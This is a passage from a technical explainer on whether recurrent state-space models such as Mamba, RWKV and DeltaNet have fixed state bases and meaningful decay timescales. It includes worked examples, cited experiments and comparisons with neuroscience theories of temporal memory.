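Still, one reason to prefer the rotating description is that its write map depends only on the current and previous tokens, while the write map for g_t depends on every earlier token through Θ_t. The transition matrix for g_t looks simpler only because the maps around it store part of the memory.

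### One decay for many planes

Mamba-3 gives every pair in a head the same decay α_t but its own rotation angle. Once the rotations are moved into the write and read maps, the whole head can use a single set of decay factors, as in Mamba-2.

All the planes in a head therefore have the same time constant and differ only in their rotation angles. If two planes rotate by equal or opposite angles at every token, they can mix, and the transition matrix no longer identifies either one. Otherwise, the matrix distinguishes them even though they decay at the same rate.

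A state of 128 real numbers per channel contains 64 planes. If their angles are distinct, the rotating recurrence leaves one complex factor per plane undetermined, or 128 free real numbers, compared with 16,384 for the Mamba-2 recurrence. In the coordinates of g_t, however, the transition matrix is again a multiple of the identity, so it doesn't distinguish any planes. The planes can then be identified only from the rotation of the write and read maps, in which both coordinates of a pair follow the same accumulated angle.

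The shared decay is a design choice. Rochau's HybridMamba, which combines features of all three Mamba versions, allows decay rates to vary within a head. In language models of about 500 million parameters, a HybridMamba version in which 75% of the state rotated had a slightly higher loss than Mamba-3. Each configuration was trained only once, so this isn't strong evidence for either design.

Within each plane, the choice of axes can be more arbitrary in Mamba-3 than in Mamba-2. Mamba-3 drops the short convolution and the SiLU activation that keeps Mamba-2's weights from absorbing a rotation. Its RMS normalization divides by a quantity that rotations leave unchanged, so rotating the weights and biases behind both the input and output maps by a fixed angle within a plane gives exactly the same outputs. Separate learnable gains on the two entries of a pair would generally prevent this. Without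 them, only training, for example with Adam, could favour particular axes.

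## Does the basis stay fixed when the transition depends on the input?

In a selective model, the transition matrix changes from token to token. Each matrix could have its own eigenvectors, so coordinates that update independently at one token might mix at the next. This never happens in Mamba and several of its relatives, but it does in DeltaNet and the models built on it, because each of their transitions erases one direction of the state that depends on the token.

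### One basis for every token

The theorem that showed all of Mamba's channels share a basis also applies across tokens. Rochau considers every transition matrix a layer could produce, for any input at any step. One fixed basis diagonalizes them all exactly when each matrix has a full set of eigenvectors and every pair commutes.

If one basis diagonalizes all the matrices, they must commute, because diagonal matrices multiply entry by entry and a change of basis preserves commutation. Conversely, suppose A and A′ are diagonalizable and commute, and v is an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue λ. Then A(A′v) = A′(Av) = λ(A′v), so A′ sends v to a vector in the same eigenspace of A. If the eigenvalues of A all differ, that eigenspace is a line, so v is also an eigenvector of A′. If some eigenvalues coincide, each eigenspace of A still has a basis of eigenvectors of A′. A layer can produce infinitely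 many N×N matrices, but they are all linear combinations of at most N² of them, so a basis that diagonalizes those diagonalizes the rest.

Transition matrices that commute don't always share a basis of eigenvectors. One component of H3, an earlier state-space model, has a constant transition matrix that moves every number in the state one place along. Its transitions commute because the matrix is the same at every step, but when the state has more than one coordinate, the matrix has too few eigenvectors to form a basis. If the input enters at the first place, the coordinates hold the latest input, the one before it, and so on, so each has an exact meaning even though it isn't a mode.

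When a common basis exists, the argument used for distinct decay rates also shows how unique it is. If λ_{j,t} and λ′_{i,t} are the multipliers of old coordinate j and new coordinate i at token t, a change of basis T that keeps every transition diagonal must satisfy (λ′_{i,t} − λ_{j,t}) T_ij = 0 at every token. Two coordinates can therefore mix only if their multipliers agree for every possible input.

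This criterion does not depend on the write map B_t or the read map C_t, so both can vary with the input in any way without changing the axes.

### Mamba's step size changes speeds, not axes

Since A is constant and diagonal in Mamba, every transition exp(Δ_t A) is diagonal too, and all of them commute. For the running example, three step sizes give:

| Step size | First multiplier | Second multiplier | Time constants in tokens |
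| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 95 and 14 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 9.5 and 1.4 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 4.7 and 0.7 |

The first time constant is always 6.6 times the second, and the two coordinates never exchange anything.

Any constant A with a full set of eigenvectors keeps the basis fixed, even if it isn't stored as a diagonal matrix. Such a matrix can be written as A = QΛQ⁻¹ with Λ diagonal, so exp(Δ_t A) = Q exp(Δ_t Λ) Q⁻¹. Q therefore stays the same when the step size Δ_t varies with the token. Mamba-3's input-dependent rotations are also compatible with a fixed basis, in complex coordinates, because they always take place in the same planes and rotations in the same plane commute.

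The order of the tokens after an input doesn't affect how much that input fades, because exp(Δ_1 A) exp(Δ_2 A) = exp((Δ_1 + Δ_2) A). If the next three tokens have step sizes of 1, 2 and 0.1, the first mode keeps 72% of the input and the second keeps 12%, whatever order the steps come in.

Selectivity doesn't help to identify Mamba's modes, however, because two modes with the same rate in A have the same multiplier at every token.

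### Gated linear attention and RWKV-6

Gated linear attention (GLA) and RWKV-6 come from research on simplifying a transformer's attention so that it can run as a recurrence. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution*, give the two models the same update. With vectors written as columns, it is

H_t = diag(w_t) H_{t−1} + k_t v_tᵀ

The state H_t is a matrix with one row for each coordinate of the key k_t. The key serves as the write map, and the value v_t is the content to store. The vector w_t holds a separate decay for each key coordinate, and the model recomputes these decays at every token.

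Every transition is diagonal in the stored coordinates, so these coordinates are a fixed basis. Rochau places GLA in this class. RWKV-6 belongs there too because it uses the same update, though his classification doesn't list it. The basis covers only the rows of the state. All the value channels in a row share one decay, so the recurrence doesn't single out any value axes.

Unlike in Mamba, the ratio between two decays can change in these models. Suppose two coordinates have decays of 0.99 and 0.5 at one token, and 0.5 and 0.99 at another. After both tokens, each coordinate keeps 49.5% of its initial value, so their average decay is the same, but they still can't mix because their decays differ at each token. The axes are fixed, but which coordinate decays more slowly depends on the text.

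### A basis that moves with the text

So far the basis has been the same for every input and at every step. A much larger set of rewritings becomes possible if the basis can depend on everything the model has read. Let Q_t be an invertible matrix computed from the tokens up to t, and define a new state g_t = Q_t⁻¹h_t. Substituting h_t = Q_t g_t into the recurrence gives

g_t = (Q_t⁻¹ A_t Q_{t−1}) g_{t−1} + Q_t⁻¹ B_t x_t

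y_t = C_t Q_t g_t

If all the transitions are invertible, Q_t can be the product of all of them so far, A_t A_{t−1} ⋯ A_1. Then Q_t = A_t Q_{t−1}, so the matrix in brackets becomes the identity and the new state never decays. Rochau proves that any recurrence with invertible transitions has an equivalent whose transition is the identity.

In the first worked example, the eigenvalues were 0.9 and 0.5, the inputs were 1, 0 and 2, and the output was the first coordinate minus the second. The rewriting divides each coordinate by the decay accumulated since the start:

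| Step | Original state | Accumulated decay | Rewritten state | Output of both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1, 1 | 0.9, 0.5 | 1.11, 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9, 0.5 | 0.81, 0.25 | 1.11, 2 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 2.81, 2.25 | 0.729, 0.125 | 3.85, 18 | 0.56 |

The rewritten state stays the same at step 2, where the input is zero. Forgetting now happens in the read map, which multiplies the state by the accumulated decay before computing the output. To compensate, the write map stores each new input at a larger scale than the one before.

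Every transition in the rewritten layer is the identity, and any invertible mixing of the layer's coordinates leaves the transitions unchanged, so the rewriting has removed both the decay rates and the axes. A different choice of Q_t can give the layer any nonzero decay rates, such as 0.5 for the mode that had 0.9. The outputs of a selective model alone therefore determine neither its decay rates nor its basis.

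This doesn't contradict the earlier result that outputs determine the eigenvalues of a time-invariant layer. That result applies when the write and read maps are constant, but the rewritten maps change at every step. In a selective model the original maps change too, so this doesn't distinguish the original from the rewritten version.

Mamba uses the same rule at every position to compute B_t, C_t and Δ_t from the current token and the few before it that its short convolution covers. The rewritten maps, however, depend on the step size of every token since the start of the text, as did those in the version of Mamba-3 without a rotating state. A fixed change of basis never enlarges the window of tokens used to compute the maps.

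Limiting each map to a short window of tokens would not determine the decay at each token if the basis could still vary within that window. Suppose a mode has a decay of 0.9 at every token, and a rewriting doubles its coordinate only at commas. The multiplier becomes 1.8 at a comma that follows a word and 0.45 at the next word. At commas, the write weight doubles and the read weight halves, so the output stays the same. Each map still depends on at most two tokens. Rochau shows that such a rewriting can change the total decay over any stretch of text only by a bounded factor, here at most 2. The outputs therefore nearly determine long-run forgetting, but they determine the decay at a single token only if the basis is fixed.

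The full rewriting is also impractical for long texts. After 1,000 tokens, the write weight of the mode with eigenvalue 0.5 would be 2^1000, or about 10^301. Fast code for Mamba-2's kind of recurrence uses the same rescaling, but restarts it in every short chunk of tokens so that the factors don't grow too large.

### DeltaNet erases along directions that don't commute

When a diagonal model decays a coordinate, it weakens everything stored there. Peng and colleagues call decay "a blunt tool" because it can't remove only the value stored under one key. DeltaNet, which dates from 2021, can. Its update is

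H_t = (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) H_{t−1} + β_t k_t v_tᵀ

where the key k_t has length 1 and β_t is a number between 0 and 1. With β_t = 1, the transition erases whatever the state holds in the direction of the key, and the second term writes the new value there. Reading the state along k_t afterwards returns exactly v_t. Smaller values of β_t replace only a fraction. Siems, Carstensen and colleagues (2025), in *DeltaProduct*, describe the update as one step of gradient descent on the squared difference between what the state returns for the key and the value it should return.

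Take β = 1 and two keys, (1, 0) and (1, 1)/√2. The transition for (1, 0) has rows (0, 0) and (0, 1), so it erases the first coordinate. The transition for (1, 1)/√2 has rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), so it erases what the two coordinates have in common. Their products are:

| Order of erasing | Rows of the product | Effect on the state (0, 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0), then (1, 1)/√2 | (0, −0.5), (0, 0.5) | (−0.5, 0.5) |
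| (1, 1)/√2, then (1, 0) | (0, 0), (−0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) |

The product of the two transitions depends on their order, so no fixed basis makes both diagonal. The decay rates of the individual transitions also stop being useful, because each transition has eigenvalues 0 and 1, but their product has eigenvalues 0 and 0.5 in either order.

For general keys, Rochau gives the difference between the two orders as

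ββ′(k · k′)(kk′ᵀ − k′kᵀ)

This is zero only if the keys are perpendicular or parallel, or if one of the β's is zero. If every pair of a layer's keys were perpendicular or parallel, the keys would form a fixed basis, and each coordinate would hold the value for one key. But a state with 128 key dimensions can have at most 128 such directions.

The difference between applying two transitions in one order and in the other depends on the angle between their keys, and is largest at 45°, the angle in the example. Two random directions in 128 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.09, which makes the difference about a sixth as large. Most pairs of transitions could therefore nearly commute if the keys were spread out at random. But training could favor similar keys for related tokens, and Rochau doesn't measure how trained keys are arranged. Rochau does show that a small change in the weights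 can't make a non-commuting pair commute.

The table also illustrates a test that uses only a layer's inputs and outputs. The test is to write a value at one token, read it at a later token, and swap two of the tokens in between. If the swap changes the written value's contribution to the output, no diagonal layer of finite size that computes its coefficients from single tokens by a fixed rule can even approximate that behaviour. In the example, a value written as (0, 1) and read from the first coordinate contributes −0.5 in one order and 0 in the other.

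DeltaNet also has an equivalent form in which nothing decays or mixes, provided its transitions are invertible, as they are for any β strictly between 0 and 1. The write and read maps of this form must contain the ordered running product of all the transitions, which moves the difficult part of the computation into those maps.

### Three relatives of DeltaNet

Gated DeltaNet multiplies DeltaNet's transition by a single decay per head, which scales the difference between the two orders of multiplication but doesn't remove it. DeltaProduct applies several erase-and-write steps per token, each with its own key, so its transition is a product of several matrices of DeltaNet's form.

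RWKV-7 changes more. Peng and colleagues write vectors as rows and put the state to the left of its transition, which is diag(w) − κ̂ᵀ(a ⊙ κ̂), where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. With column vectors, the same transition is

diag(w_t) − (a_t ⊙ κ̂_t) κ̂_tᵀ

The vector w_t contains a decay for each coordinate, as in RWKV-6. The removal key κ̂_t is the direction to erase, and it can differ from the key under which the model stores the new value. The vector a_t has an entry between 0 and 1 for each coordinate and has the same role as DeltaNet's β_t. If w_t and a_t each have the same value in every coordinate, the transition has the same form as Gated DeltaNet's, so RWKV-7 can also produce non-commuting transitions.

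### Which axes survive

Without a fixed diagonal basis, a layer's coordinates could still be special for another reason. For any rotation R,

R(I − βkkᵀ)Rᵀ = I − β(Rk)(Rk)ᵀ

The right-hand side is another DeltaNet transition, with key Rk, so all rotated coordinate systems are equivalent for this architecture. Siems and colleagues compute each key by multiplying the token vector by a weight matrix W and scaling the result to length 1. Replacing W with RW rotates every key, and rotating the read vectors in the same way restores the original outputs. With 128 key dimensions, the choice of rotation has 8,128 free parameters. The same argument applies to Gated DeltaNet and to each factor in DeltaProduct.

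Stretching one coordinate, however, can produce a transition that DeltaNet can't, because DeltaNet's transitions are always symmetric. For example, doubling the first coordinate turns the transition with rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5) into one with rows (0.5, −1) and (−0.25, 0.5). DeltaNet therefore fixes relative lengths and angles but not the axes, while Mamba-1 fixes the axes and lets each coordinate be rescaled. It makes sense to compare how much a DeltaNet state holds along two keys, but the recurrence gives no special meaning to "the fifth coordinate".

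RWKV-7's diagonal part makes the choice of coordinates matter again. A rotation turns diag(w_t) into a matrix with off-diagonal entries, unless the decays it mixes are equal. In two dimensions, this doesn't settle whether the basis is fixed, because the removal term could absorb those entries. For example, a diagonal matrix with entries 0.9 and 0.5, rotated by 45°, equals a diagonal matrix with 0.9 in both places minus a term of the form 0.4κ̂κ̂ᵀ. But each RWKV-7 head has 64 key dimensions and only one removal term, which it already uses for erasing, so in general it can't represent both the rotated decays and the rotated removal term.

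Other parts of RWKV-7 also act on each coordinate separately. The model multiplies the key by a learned number for each coordinate to get the removal key, and in the released models these numbers range from about −5.3 to 9.4. The entries of a_t come from a sigmoid, which keeps them between 0 and 1, so the weights generally can't compensate for stretching one coordinate relative to another. The coordinates can still be reordered or change sign. RWKV-7 therefore singles out its coordinates more strictly than Mamba-1 does, even though they don't evolve independently.

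| Model | Transition | Same diagonal basis at every token? | Changes of basis the transitions allow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mamba-1 | exp(Δ_t A) | Yes | Reordering, rescaling |
| GLA, RWKV-6 | diag(w_t) | Yes | Reordering, rescaling |
| Mamba-2 | a_t I | Yes, any basis | Any invertible mixing |
| DeltaNet | I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ | No | Rotations, reflections |
| Gated DeltaNet | Scalar times DeltaNet's | No | Rotations, reflections |
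| DeltaProduct | Product of several of DeltaNet's | No | Rotations, reflections |
| RWKV-7 | diag(w_t) − (a_t ⊙ κ̂_t)κ̂_tᵀ | No | Reordering, sign changes |

The table assumes distinct decays where a model has them, and ignores a common scale for the whole state.

The steps that produce the keys can further restrict which changes of basis DeltaNet allows. Scaling a key to length 1 adds no restriction, because rotations preserve length. Applying an activation such as SiLU to each coordinate before the scaling would rule out rotations, as it does in Mamba-2. The definition Siems and colleagues use has no such activation.

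Rochau notes that DeltaNet and its gated and multi-step versions pass their keys through a short convolution. If each coordinate has its own filter, as in Mamba-2, the weights at each filter position form a diagonal matrix. As with decay rates, a rotation can then mix two coordinates only if their filters agree at every position. A DeltaNet layer with such a convolution therefore has privileged axes, but they come from the convolution on the keys, not from the state transition.

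### What non-commuting transitions buy

Model designers give up the fixed basis so that the model can track situations that each new token changes, such as the positions of pieces in a chess game. For a simpler example, suppose a ball is under the first of three cups. Swapping the first two cups and then the last two puts the ball under the third cup, but making the same swaps in the opposite order puts it under the second.

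DeltaNet can represent a swap exactly if β can go up to 2. With β = 2 and the key (1, −1, 0)/√2, the transition swaps the first two coordinates and leaves the third unchanged. The key (0, 1, −1)/√2 swaps the last two and leaves the first unchanged. These keys are neither parallel nor perpendicular, so the transitions don't commute. Each coordinate has a clear meaning in this idealized solution, because it stands for one cup, but no coordinate is an eigenvector of both swaps. A rotated set of weights would work equally well and would spread each cup over several coordinates.

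*Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) separates the benefit of negative eigenvalues from that of non-diagonal transitions. It proves that a model needs a negative or complex eigenvalue to solve parity for inputs of arbitrary length. Counting modulo 3 requires some product of a model's transitions to have complex eigenvalues. Real diagonal matrices cannot meet this requirement because their products are also real and diagonal. Each DeltaNet transition has only real eigenvalues, but the product of two reflections along different keys is a rotation, which can have complex eigenvalues.

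In one experiment, they trained models on sequences of 3 to 40 elements and tested them on lengths from 40 to 256. Scores run from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect accuracy, and each is the best of three runs:

| Model | Eigenvalues allowed | Parity | Modular arithmetic without brackets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mamba | 0 to 1 | 0.000 | 0.095 |
| Mamba | −1 to 1 | 1.000 | 0.241 |
| DeltaNet | 0 to 1 | 0.017 | 0.314 |
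| DeltaNet | −1 to 1 | 1.000 | 0.971 |

Mamba can have negative eigenvalues without losing its fixed basis. On modular arithmetic, negative eigenvalues helped Mamba only a little, while DeltaNet scored nearly perfectly.

Grazzi and colleagues also had models track the order of five objects. When each input either swapped two objects or changed nothing, a single DeltaNet layer with eigenvalues down to −1 learned the task fully. A five-layer DeltaNet limited to positive eigenvalues generalized only slightly beyond the training length, and Mamba did poorly with either range. When inputs could rearrange all five objects arbitrarily, every model failed completely before sequences reached length 30. Splitting each rearrangement over four tokens let the five-layer DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues handle about 50 rearrangements.

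DeltaProduct builds this splitting into the layer. A rearrangement that moves m objects takes at most m − 1 swaps, so a layer with enough steps per token can make the whole rearrangement within one token. In experiments by Siems and colleagues, one layer with two steps per token learned to track the order of three objects, while DeltaNet, with one step, needed three layers. They also prove that two DeltaNet layers are enough in principle, so training didn't find the smallest solution. Running time grows in proportion to the number of steps.

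Peng and colleagues prove that a single RWKV-7 layer can track the order of five objects. They also prove that a fixed number of layers can recognize any regular language, meaning any pattern a finite-state machine can check. Their released language models allow only part of the possible range of negative eigenvalues because training became unstable when the range was wider.

The benefit for ordinary language is less clear. Grazzi and colleagues trained DeltaNet models of up to 1.3 billion parameters with and without negative eigenvalues. The models with negative eigenvalues had similar but slightly worse validation perplexity, and they had better perplexity on code and mathematics when sequences were longer than those used in training. Both versions have non-commuting transitions, so this comparison doesn't show what those transitions contribute.

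*Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (Merrill, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) places these models in a hierarchy of problem classes. Mamba and transformers can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Tracking arbitrary rearrangements of five objects is among the hardest problems in NC¹, which computer scientists widely believe, but haven't proved, is larger than TC⁰. DeltaNet and RWKV-7 can solve some of the hardest problems in PNC¹, a class that contains NC¹. As the theory predicts, models with transitions like those of DeltaNet and RWKV-7 learned a task that involves multiplying a long chain of matrices, while Mamba and transformers did not. Only recurrent networks with nonlinear state updates did well on a graph-connectivity task that the theory predicts none of these other models can solve.

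The hierarchy also includes permutation-diagonal models, which track rearrangements without blending coordinates the way DeltaNet does. Their transitions have the form P_t D_t. The diagonal matrix D_t scales each coordinate, and P_t then moves each one whole to a new position, sometimes adding two together. These transitions generally don't commute, so they don't share a basis of eigenvectors. According to Merrill and colleagues, they can still solve the hardest problems in NC¹. The coordinates remain special as a set, because every transition sends each coordinate axis to a coordinate axis or to zero. But a stored item moves between coordinates as the text goes on, so a researcher would have to track its position.

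## Do decay rates form a set of memories on different timescales?

In Mamba-1, unlike in a permutation-diagonal model, a stored item doesn't move between coordinates, and each coordinate keeps its own entry in A. One could therefore label the coordinates by timescale, with slow modes as long-term memory and fast modes as short-term memory. In a neuroscience theory of memories built this way, a set of modes with different decay rates can record what happened when, but a single mode can't. Neuroscientists have compared this theory with recordings from animals.

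### Decaying units and the Laplace transform

A leaky integrator is a unit that adds up its input while losing what it holds at a fixed rate s:

dF/dt = −sF + f(t)

This is a single real mode in continuous time. Its value at time t is

F(s) = ∫ e^(−su) f(t − u) du, with u running from 0 to infinity,

where u is how long ago an input arrived. This integral is the Laplace transform of the past input, so a bank of leaky integrators with different rates holds samples of that transform, as Daniels and Howard (2024) explain in *Continuous Attractor Networks for Laplace Neural Manifolds*.

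The first worked example, with two modes, works the same way in discrete steps. After the inputs 1, 0 and 2, a mode with eigenvalue λ and write weight 1 holds 2 + 0·λ + 1·λ², which is 2.81 at λ = 0.9 and 2.25 at λ = 0.5. Each mode evaluates the same polynomial, whose coefficients are the past inputs, at its own λ. N distinct modes therefore determine the last N inputs exactly if all earlier inputs were zero. With longer histories, many input sequences produce the same state, and in practice small errors in the state can ruin the reconstruction even for histories much shorter than N.

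Suppose that only one input has arrived, of unknown size and at an unknown time. If the slow mode holds 1.458, the input could have been 1.458 at the current token, or it could have been 2 and arrived three tokens ago. If the fast mode holds 0.25, the ratio of the slow value to the fast value is 5.83, which is (0.9/0.5)³, so the input arrived three tokens ago and its size was 0.25/0.5³ = 2. This calculation fails if there has been more than one input. Applied to the state (2.81, 2.25), it gives a single input of 2.92 that arrived 0.4 tokens ago.

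### From fading units to units that prefer a delay

Shankar and Howard proposed in 2010 that the brain pairs such a bank with a second population of units, which computes an approximate inverse of the Laplace transform. Each unit in this second population responds most strongly at a particular time after an input. Howard (2022), in *Formal models of memory based on temporally-varying representations*, recounts that he and Shankar wanted to overcome limitations of earlier models, in which a slowly changing context links memories.

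Subtracting one mode from another is a crude version of this step. In the first worked example, the difference 0.9^k − 0.5^k was largest three tokens after an input. For two modes with rates s and 2s, the difference e^(−su) − e^(−2su) peaks at u = 0.69/s, always at a height of 0.25:

| Time constants of the two modes (tokens) | Delay at which the difference peaks (tokens) |
| --- | --- |
| 2.5 and 1.25 | 1.7 |
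| 5 and 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 10 and 5 | 6.9 |
| 20 and 10 | 13.9 |

The four response curves have the same shape, stretched by different amounts, so the later peaks are also wider. The mathematician Emil Post found a more precise inverse, which uses the kth derivative of F with respect to s. A network can approximate this derivative by combining units with neighbouring decay rates. The resulting unit responds to an input of age u in proportion to u^k e^(−su), which peaks at u = k/s. Larger values of k make the peak narrower but require finer differences between units, which magnifies noise.

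Howard and Hasselmo (2020) acknowledge in *Cognitive computation using neural representations of time and space in the Laplace domain* that a finite number of neurons can only approximate the inverse. The blur grows in proportion to the delay, so the memory is less precise about events further in the past. Daniels and Howard space the decay rates geometrically, so that each is a fixed multiple of the one before. As an event recedes, the pattern of activity then shifts along the bank by the same number of units each time the event's age doubles.

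The two populations represent one memory in two coordinate systems. *"What" × "When" working memory representations using Laplace Neural Manifolds* (Sarkar, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) shows that the populations produce very different dynamics even though a linear map connects them. In the decaying population, the activity for each stimulus stays in a stable subspace, while in the delay-tuned population it rotates. When the map is invertible, it is a change of state basis, so the delay-tuned coordinates hold the same information as the modes but don't update independently.

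### Cells that fade and cells that fire in sequence

The theory's two kinds of unit resemble two kinds of cell in the brain. One kind, temporal context cells, is found in the entorhinal cortex, which passes information to the hippocampus. These cells change their firing soon after an event and then gradually return to baseline. *Internally generated time in the rodent hippocampus is logarithmically compressed* reports that the cells' time constants ranged up to several minutes in rats exploring an enclosure. In monkeys looking at images, they ranged from a few hundred milliseconds to several seconds.

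Time cells in the hippocampus fire in sequence after an event, so the time since the event can be decoded from which cell is firing, as Howard explains. Howard and Hasselmo cite recordings in which different stimuli triggered different sequences, later cells fired for longer, and fewer cells covered the more distant past. These findings fit a blurred inverse transform. *Hierarchical temporal receptive windows and zero-shot timescale generalization* adds that the time constants of hippocampal time cells appear evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale.

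In 2020 Howard and Hasselmo knew of only two studies that had found the decaying cells. More recently, *Neural population dynamics and temporal context cells in macaque medial parietal cortex* reported them in another brain region, in monkeys watching videos. The paper attributes the record of elapsed time to the relative activity of neurons that relax at different rates, as in the two-mode calculation but on a larger scale. It explicitly rejects the idea that individual neurons label particular moments.

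These recordings show that both types of response exist, but not that the hippocampus computes one from the other. Delayed peaks can also arise from a chain of integrators, each feeding the next. *A time-causal and time-recursive scale-covariant scale-space representation of temporal signals* notes that such a model would need fewer units if its time constants were spaced logarithmically.

### Converting Mamba's parameters into tokens

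In Mamba's notation, the earlier formula for a mode's time constant is τ = 1/(|A|Δ) tokens. Here are the time constants for five of the sixteen rates with which every Mamba-1 channel starts training:

| Entry in A | τ if Δ = 0.05 | τ if Δ = 0.005 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 20 | 200 |
| −2 | 10 | 100 |
| −4 | 5 | 50 |
| −8 | 2.5 | 25 |
| −16 | 1.25 | 12.5 |

At a step size of 0.05, these are the modes in the earlier table of differences, so a new Mamba layer already has modes that can be combined into delay-tuned units. But its decay rates are evenly spaced, while the theory calls for geometric spacing. Nine of the sixteen modes have time constants of 2.5 tokens or less, and only two reach 10. Within a channel, the slowest mode initially lasts only 16 times as long as the fastest. A wider range has to come from differences in step size between channels, or from training.

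Because the step size varies between tokens, a mode fades over a stretch of text by the factor exp(−|A| × the sum of the step sizes), as Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025) write in *Mamba Modulation*. Its time constant over that stretch should therefore be calculated from the average step size. For example, if the step size is 0.01 for 40 tokens and 1 for the next, a mode with A = −1 keeps 25% of its value over the 41 tokens, which corresponds to a time constant of 29 tokens. Averaging the time constants of the individual tokens (100 for each of the first 40 and 1 for the last) would give 98 tokens, more than three times too long.

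A mode in Mamba therefore fades with accumulated step size rather than with the number of tokens. Goffinet, Hanks and Carlson (2026), in *HiPPO Zoo*, describe a similar mechanism as a warping of time. They show that multiplying a memory's whole update by a positive signal is equivalent to running the original memory on a clock that speeds up and slows down. In Howard and Hasselmo's theory, an animal's speed can likewise multiply the rates and inputs of all the units, so that the bank holds a transform over distance travelled instead of time.

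### Why A alone is not a timescale

In Mamba's recurrence, as in S4D's, a change in step size can offset a change in the decay rates. Replacing (A, Δ, B) with (cA, Δ/c, cB) leaves the recurrence unchanged for any positive number c, so an entry of −1 in A could equally be −10 if Δ and B were rescaled to match.

Mamba-1's channels all share one write map, B, so B can absorb c only if c is the same in every channel. A channel can still have its own c if B is unchanged, because the channel's state then shrinks by a factor of c and the weights that carry its output can restore the scale. Comparing entries of A between channels is therefore as unreliable as comparing them between layers.

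Softplus limits how far Mamba's trainable weights can make this exchange. It sets Δ = log(1 + e^z), where z is a linear function of the token plus a bias. When Δ is small, it nearly equals e^z, so subtracting log 2 from the bias nearly halves it. For larger steps this fails:

| Original Δ | Δ after subtracting log 2 from the bias | Exact half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.0253 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.5 |
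| 5 | 4.31 | 2.5 |

The exchange is therefore close to a weight symmetry only when a channel's steps are always small. Either way, a mode's time constant depends on both A and Δ.

Some published analyses nevertheless treat exp(A) as a measure of memory. In *Timesteps of Mamba Align with Human Reading Times*, Yamamoto, Isono and colleagues (2026) find that most values in a small Mamba model are near zero, but that layers 16 and 17 have a larger share near 0.5 than the model as a whole. They take this as a sign that the two layers retain information longer. A value of 0.5 gives a time constant of 14 tokens if Δ is 0.1 and 144 tokens if Δ is 0.01, so comparing how long layers retain information also requires their step sizes.

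Lu and colleagues plot the same quantity for a Mamba-2 model with 1.3 billion parameters and find values near 0 and near 1 in every layer. Because Mamba-2 has one rate per head, these values vary between heads, not between modes within a head. They also report that rescaling A helps models handle texts longer than those in training, in settings where rescaling Δ fails. Multiplying A or Δ by the same factor has the same effect on decay, but changing Δ also changes how strongly the layer writes to the state. The advantage of rescaling A must therefore come from leaving the writes unchanged or from rescaling some rates more than others, so it doesn't show that A is the true timescale.

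### The rates that training produces

Chae (2026), in *Infrared Universality of Collective Dynamics across Transformer and State-Space Architectures*, measured the learned decay rates in a 370-million-parameter Mamba model. The entries of A ranged in size from about 10⁻⁵ to more than 10⁴, with a similar distribution in all 48 layers. Most were intermediate, with a sparser tail of slow rates. In one layer, Chae also multiplied the rates by the step sizes for texts of up to 512 tokens. Most of the step sizes were small, and the products ranged from about 10⁻⁷ to more than 10⁴.

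These extremes correspond to time constants from 10 million tokens down to a small fraction of one token. Differences within much of that range have no practical effect. Over 512 tokens, a mode with a time constant of 100,000 tokens keeps 99.5% of its value, and one with 10 million keeps 99.995%. At the other end, every mode with a product above about 5 loses more than 99% of its value in a single token. The products are also pooled across all tokens, so one mode with a highly variable step size contributes many different rates. The preprint covers a single model, but its measurements make it unlikely that all the modes have ended up with similar decay rates.

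Chae also reports a broad range of slow rates for entire Mamba blocks, and a similar range for transformer blocks. These rates come from the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes how a block's outputs respond to small changes in its inputs. According to Chae's derivation, the eigenvalues depend only on how the output at each token responds to the input at that same token, so they don't measure how long the block retains information about earlier tokens.

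Das and Zhu make the opposite claim in a conference abstract, *Understanding and Fixing Bottlenecks in State Space Models*. They attribute Mamba's bias toward recent inputs to decay values that "collapse into a narrow range". The remedy they describe, polarization, was introduced by Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025) in *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*. Polarization fixes one mode's multiplier at 1, so that its state never decays, and another's at 0, so that it holds only the current input. Wang and colleagues report that this consistently improves recall of distant tokens.

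Their central theorem is that if all the multipliers lie between 0 and 1, an input's influence on later outputs shrinks at least exponentially with distance, at a rate set by the largest multiplier. The theorem does not constrain how the multipliers are spread. A layer with multipliers spread evenly from 0.01 to 0.9999 would meet this condition, and the bound would then have a time constant of about 10,000 tokens.

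Their experiments do show that Mamba has a strong bias toward recent inputs. They trained models to classify images fed in as a sequence of 1,024 pixels followed by a classification token. Adding noise to the last 32 pixels lowered Mamba's accuracy from 67.4% to 12.6%, while adding it to the first 32 lowered it only to 65.8%. A transformer's accuracy fell from 58.0% to 53.5% with noise in the last 32 pixels and to 44.7% with noise in the first 32.

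They also plotted the logarithm of an input's influence against its distance for Mamba models of several sizes and found roughly straight lines. A single decay rate produces a straight line. If many rates contributed about equally, the line would flatten with distance as the fast modes dropped out. Both findings could hold if the weights contain a wide range of rates but the outputs depend mainly on a few. Neither paper measures how much each mode contributes.

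### Long memory in whole channels

Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, looked for long-term memory directly, mainly in the 7-billion-parameter Falcon Mamba. They gave the model a list of statements such as "Mike likes Sara" and asked it to complete one of them. The model was more accurate on statements near the beginning and end of the list than on those in the middle. Psychologists find the same pattern in people and call the two advantages primacy and recency.

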